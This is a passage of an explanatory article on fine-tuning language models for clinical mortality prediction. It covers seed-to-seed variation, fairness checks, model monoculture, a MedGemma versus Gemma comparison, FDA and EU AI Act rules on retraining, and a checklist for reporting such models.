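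The fairness advantage also has to be real. Amir and colleagues found that a small gap between groups on validation data may be luck. In the example above, run A2 responds to gender as little as B does on average, but this is unusual among A's runs. A hospital that deployed A2 would keep this low sensitivity to gender only until it retrained the model.

A model can also treat groups unequally even if its predictions barely change when a note is edited. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that made identical predictions, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Similarly, a clinical model could ignore the word "woman" and still underestimate women's risk because of other words in their notes. A developer could even search for a model that looks acceptable but produces the same disparity. The hospital therefore has to compare predicted and observed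 death rates in each group, as well as check how predictions change when notes are altered.

Choosing among equally accurate models also creates a duty to explain the choice. A patient whom the deployed model misses could ask why the hospital didn't use an equally accurate model that would have flagged them. Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. A written selection procedure at least gives the patient a reason, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since two runs of B still disagree on 2.4% of patients. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work by Ganesh to make the general point that adding selection criteria does not resolve multiplicity.

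### One model in every hospital

If every hospital used the same model, it would misjudge the same patients everywhere. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of missing a certain kind of patient. If three hospitals use different models that make errors independently, the chance that all three miss the same patient is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share one model, the chance is 20%. In practice, the chance with different models is somewhere between these two figures, because real models share many errors.

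Black and colleagues discuss the danger of algorithmic monoculture for people who apply to several lenders. They suggest that variety among equally accurate models offers some natural protection. Creel and Hellman consider arbitrary decisions a problem mainly when one system shuts the same person out everywhere.

Unlike a loan applicant, a patient in an emergency does not apply to several hospitals, so the immediate harm may be the same whether or not other hospitals use the same model. The risk from a shared model is clearer for patients who are transferred or readmitted elsewhere, and for people with a rare condition that the model handles badly. A health service that buys for many hospitals could approve two checkpoints with different pre-training, which would offer more variety than giving each hospital a different seed of the same checkpoint. No hospital should accept a clearly worse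 model for the sake of variety.

### A medical label is not evidence

When accuracy scores are close, developers may favor the model with medical training. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared MedGemma 1.5 4B, a clinically fine-tuned model from Google, with Gemma 3 4B, a general model of the same size. Each model answered 100 questions, 50 from each of two collections, and answered each question ten times. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness and safety.

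| Model | General health questions (95% interval) | Medication questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.452 (0.369 to 0.545) | 0.640 (0.539 to 0.731) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.460 (0.371 to 0.554) | 0.680 (0.573 to 0.781) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.580 (0.477 to 0.669) | 0.735 (0.646 to 0.816) |

The medical model scored slightly lower on both collections, but the intervals overlap widely. Buskila concludes that having more weights improves quality and that clinical fine-tuning makes no distinguishable difference. The claim about size is weaker than it looks because the intervals for the 4B and 12B Gemma models also overlap, and the study reports no intervals for the paired differences.

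With 50 questions per collection, the study could easily miss a difference of 0.05 between the two 4B models, and it tested only one set of weights for each. Answering questions is also a different task from predicting risk. MedGemma could still be the better starting point for a mortality model, but a hospital would have to fine-tune both models on its own notes to find out.

### Retraining an approved product

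Each retraining is a new draw from the models that the procedure can produce. The runs already trained can be used to predict the next one. With five runs whose results have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, a 95% prediction interval for one more run is

*m* ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5),

if the results are normally distributed. In the worked example, a new run of B should raise the predicted risk for faster breathing by 1.9 to 3.7 points. For A, the interval runs from −1.8 to +2.2, so nobody can predict even the direction. These intervals assume unchanged training data, and newer records add a further source of change.

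In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a plan asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three main parts for the plan: a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

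The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, and set acceptance criteria beforehand. They should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a manufacturer accepted a loss of 0.01 in AUROC at each update and compared only with the previous version, AUROC could fall by 0.05 over five updates.

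If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if the cause lies outside the plan, but the guidance does not specify whether an unlucky seed counts as such a cause. Repeated attempts make a pass more likely. If each new run has a 20% chance of meeting the criteria, the probability that at least one of five independent runs will pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will prevent bias if they reuse the same test data.

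The FDA does not ask for seeds or repeated training runs in its recommendations on retraining and performance evaluation, but a manufacturer can include them in its plan. For example, the manufacturer could require five runs at every update, limits on the spread between them, a minimum response to each behavioural test and a rule for choosing which run to release.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as automatic adaptation.

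A vendor that retrains a model in its own offices and then releases new weights does not clearly qualify for this exception. However, Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, so planned retraining may not need a new assessment. A change of checkpoint could be harder to justify without a new assessment, since the recital lists a change of software architecture as a possible reason for one. A hospital that adapts a model itself also has to check its own role, because whoever turns a system into a high-risk one may become its new provider (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

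These rules are still changing. The law firm Cooley reports that the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the delay and also lets the Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well. The Commission's page on Article 43 still shows the earlier text. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. Vendors therefore need to check both the AI Act and device law before committing to a retraining plan.

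### What a report on a fine-tuned clinical model should state

The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist covers studies of clinical prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care. McKinney and colleagues say that TRIPOD-LLM emphasises transparency and performance on specific tasks, and that many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline. They also suggest using such checklists when designing a study, which would help because a team cannot recover discarded runs or unrecorded seeds afterwards.

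Another team, or a regulator, would need the following items to judge the effects of the checkpoint and the seed. Authors can add them to whichever checklist applies.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact version, known pre-training data, and any overlap with the test notes |
| Patients | Hospitals, dates, numbers of patients and outcomes in each set, and how much text the length limit removed |
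| Fine-tuning | Which weights changed, all settings, how the team chose them, and the software and hardware |
| Runs | Number of runs, their seeds, what each seed controlled, and how many runs failed and by what definition |
| Accuracy | Every run's score, the average and the standard deviation, and whether intervals cover patients, runs or both |
| Calibration | Average predicted and observed risk before and after recalibration, and the patients used for it |
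| Decisions | The threshold, when the team set it, and the missed cases and false alarms it produces |
| Agreement | How often two runs disagree, and how many of one run's flagged patients another run misses |
| Behaviour | Each edit, its control, the expected direction, and the results of every run, including failed tests |
| Groups | Accuracy and calibration in each group, with the number of outcomes |
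| Selection | All candidates, the criteria and their date, the reasons for rejection, and the estimated cost in accuracy |
| Final test | How the patients differ from the earlier ones, and how often the team has used them |
| Deployed model | One run or an ensemble, how the team chose it, and an identifier for the exact weights |
| Retraining | What triggers it, how many runs it involves, the acceptance criteria, and what happens if a run fails |
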